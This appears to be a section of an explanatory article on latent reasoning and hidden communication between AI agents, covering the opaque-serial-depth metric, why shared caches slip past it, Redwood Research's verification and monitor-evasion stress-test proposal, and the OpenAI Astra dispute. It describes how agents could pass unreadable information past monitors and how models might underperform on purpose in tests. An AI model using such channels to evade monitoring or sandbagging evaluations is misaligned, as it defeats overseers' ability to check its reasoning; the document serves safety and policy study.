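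What counts as readable can matter even more. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and then revises them, passes extra vectors from one revision to the next. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable model if the intermediate state counts as unreadable, and 1.1 times if it counts as readable.

Sheffield and colleagues, mostly at Redwood Research, try to settle such cases based on how a developer builds the model. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from human material and the developer has neither added new kinds of output nor changed the model to use the tokens as code for other data. Blended embeddings like CIPHER's fail this test. So does a system that uses an autoencoder to turn hidden states into text and back, because the text may only encode the vectors. A company can apply the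 rule before training, but it does not account for whether the text later becomes garbled.

### Why cache sharing barely raises the depth

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, *d* the size of a hidden state, S the number of positions, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. If the bidder works on a context of 1,400 positions, its depth is about 36 × (48 + 11 + 17) = 2,736.

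Now suppose that the planner passes on its cache of 1,400 positions, which doubles the context. The bidder reads the planner's entries for each layer at that same layer, and information can then move only to higher layers, so no path is longer than a single pass through the 36 layers. Only log₂ S changes, from 11 to 12 after rounding. The reported depth rises by 1.3 per cent, to 2,772, although the bidder has received about 206 megabytes that no one can read.

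Latent steps, by contrast, increase the depth because each one adds another pass through all the layers. If the planner first takes 80 of them, the depth rises to roughly 219,000. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 in open models that reason in text. A reviewer who relied on depth would therefore notice LatentMAS immediately but could easily miss a plain cache handoff that reveals the client's whole file.

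Sheffield and colleagues suggest a second number for detecting this, the largest amount of computation in any "opaque system". Agents belong to the same opaque system if they interact without readable text in between. The planner, the bidder and the clerk form three systems if they exchange text, but if they exchange caches they form one system whose computation is the sum of all three. For a hundred agents linked this way, the number could be about a hundred times as large as for one. It also grows whenever a company builds bigger models, so it is useful mainly for spotting a sudden jump when a company links many agents.

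### Redwood's proposal for outside verification

In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that AI companies publish three kinds of information. The first is a regular report on how far their architectures allow latent reasoning or communication. Outsiders would verify the report, which would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Redwood uses opaque serial depth as its main measure. This measure has a weakness with shared caches, which the proposal mentions in a footnote, so Redwood also asks companies to describe separately how their agents communicate.

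The second is evidence from stress tests. Testers give a model a main task and a harmful side task, then try to make it complete the side task without a monitor noticing. They start with a simple instruction, then improve it, and finally fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Fine-tuning matters because a model that only received instructions might do badly on purpose. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, for example every six months.

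Redwood's sketch of these tests covers chains of thought and actions, not messages between agents. To test latent messages, testers could train the planner and the bidder to pass on a random price limit through their approved channel while the host's detectors are running. If the bidder can recover the limit and the detectors raise no alarm, the company's monitoring fails against agents with that much training. If the limit doesn't get through, the result would be weaker evidence, since the testers might not have tried hard enough.

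The third is a written policy in which a company would say which architectures it thinks could make monitoring much worse, what test results would convince it that a particular one does not, and how it weighs performance against monitoring. It would also say roughly how much of its research goes into such architectures, for instance as a share of its computing power.

The proposal would make companies reveal some intellectual property. If outsiders verify the reports through interviews, the proposal also depends on employees being honest, because an interviewer can't recalculate the depth of a secret model.

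### The dispute over Astra

A dispute in September 2026 showed how little information outsiders currently have. On 1 September, The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs a token through some of its layers several times before writing the next one. This lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing anything, and lets developers get better performance from a smaller model.

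*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) collected the first reactions. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher and one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, responded with a string of swear words. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

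Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. If the figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from the same week, called this reassuring and noted that running 32 layers twice should be no harder to monitor than running 64 layers once.

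Greenblatt asked whether the low depth was merely a setting. A developer can't add layers to an ordinary model after training, but may be able to run a looped model for more loops. The essay cites one small looped model that its developers trained with up to 32 loops and then ran with 64. But the largest looped model in the essay's review of published work uses only two, so many loops may not be worth the computation.

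The comparison with GPT-4 is also consistent with a substantial increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They also note that some looped designs share caches between rounds, which lets the depth grow with every token. In his statement, Pachocki does not say how OpenAI counted depth. Geoffrey Irving, quoted in the essay, doubts that such limits mean much. Experts on circuit complexity had told him that a bound on depth helps only if it is very low.

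The Stack reported that OpenAI was confident that changes to the architecture had not caused the drop in Astra's monitorability. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear and say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Researchers on both sides had signed the 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring (TNW, 2026), so they agreed that the text was worth protecting. But they disagreed about whether OpenAI had protected it, and people outside the company could not check.

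The dispute was about reasoning inside one model. None of these reports describes Astra's agents sending each other hidden states or caches. A looped model may communicate with other agents entirely in text, and LatentMAS builds a latent channel between models that have no loops. But the same problem would arise if the public learned of a latent channel from an anonymous source and the company answered with a single number.

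### Whether to use latent channels

The main argument for latent channels is speed. A LatentMAS team works about four times as fast as the same team using text, and Kahn reports that many businesses complain about the cost of the most advanced models. A company that runs all its agents in one data centre would get the saving, while its clients and the people its agents deal with would bear part of the risk. The measured gains in accuracy are a weaker argument, because on several benchmarks a cache from the wrong question worked about as well as one from the right question. Someone who accepts latent channels for efficiency could still limit them to agents that are all allowed to read the same data, where a leak between them matters least.

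Others would refuse to trade readable text for performance, so that no company can cite another as precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the reported change to Astra violated "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". That red line concerned reasoning within a model, but the argument applies at least as well to messages between agents. Sheffield and colleagues would prefer companies to avoid deep recurrent models altogether. If that proves impossible, they still advise against groups of agents that communicate in opaque state, and warn that connecting such agents may be very easy once the models exist.

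A ban on latent messages is simpler to check than a promise to monitor them well. The ban would need an exception for servers that reuse a cache only to save computation. The main objection is that a company that refuses latent channels may lose business to one that uses them. A ban also can't guarantee that text stays informative. Astra's chain of thought became less useful to monitors even though Astra had no known latent channel.

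Redwood's proposal leaves room for a company to adopt a suspect architecture if tests show that monitoring still works. This avoids banning harmless uses, but the company has to decide in advance what result would count as failure. That is difficult for latent messages, because it is much easier to prove with a swap test or a decoder that a secret gets through than to prove that none does. The company also has a commercial reason to accept weak evidence, so Redwood wants outsiders to run their own tests.

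OpenAI has made a similar commitment for monitoring, though not for latent communication specifically. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI states in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but doesn't explain how it would define the limit. Without a definition, an outside reviewer can't tell whether a given change, such as letting agents share their caches, would cross the limit.
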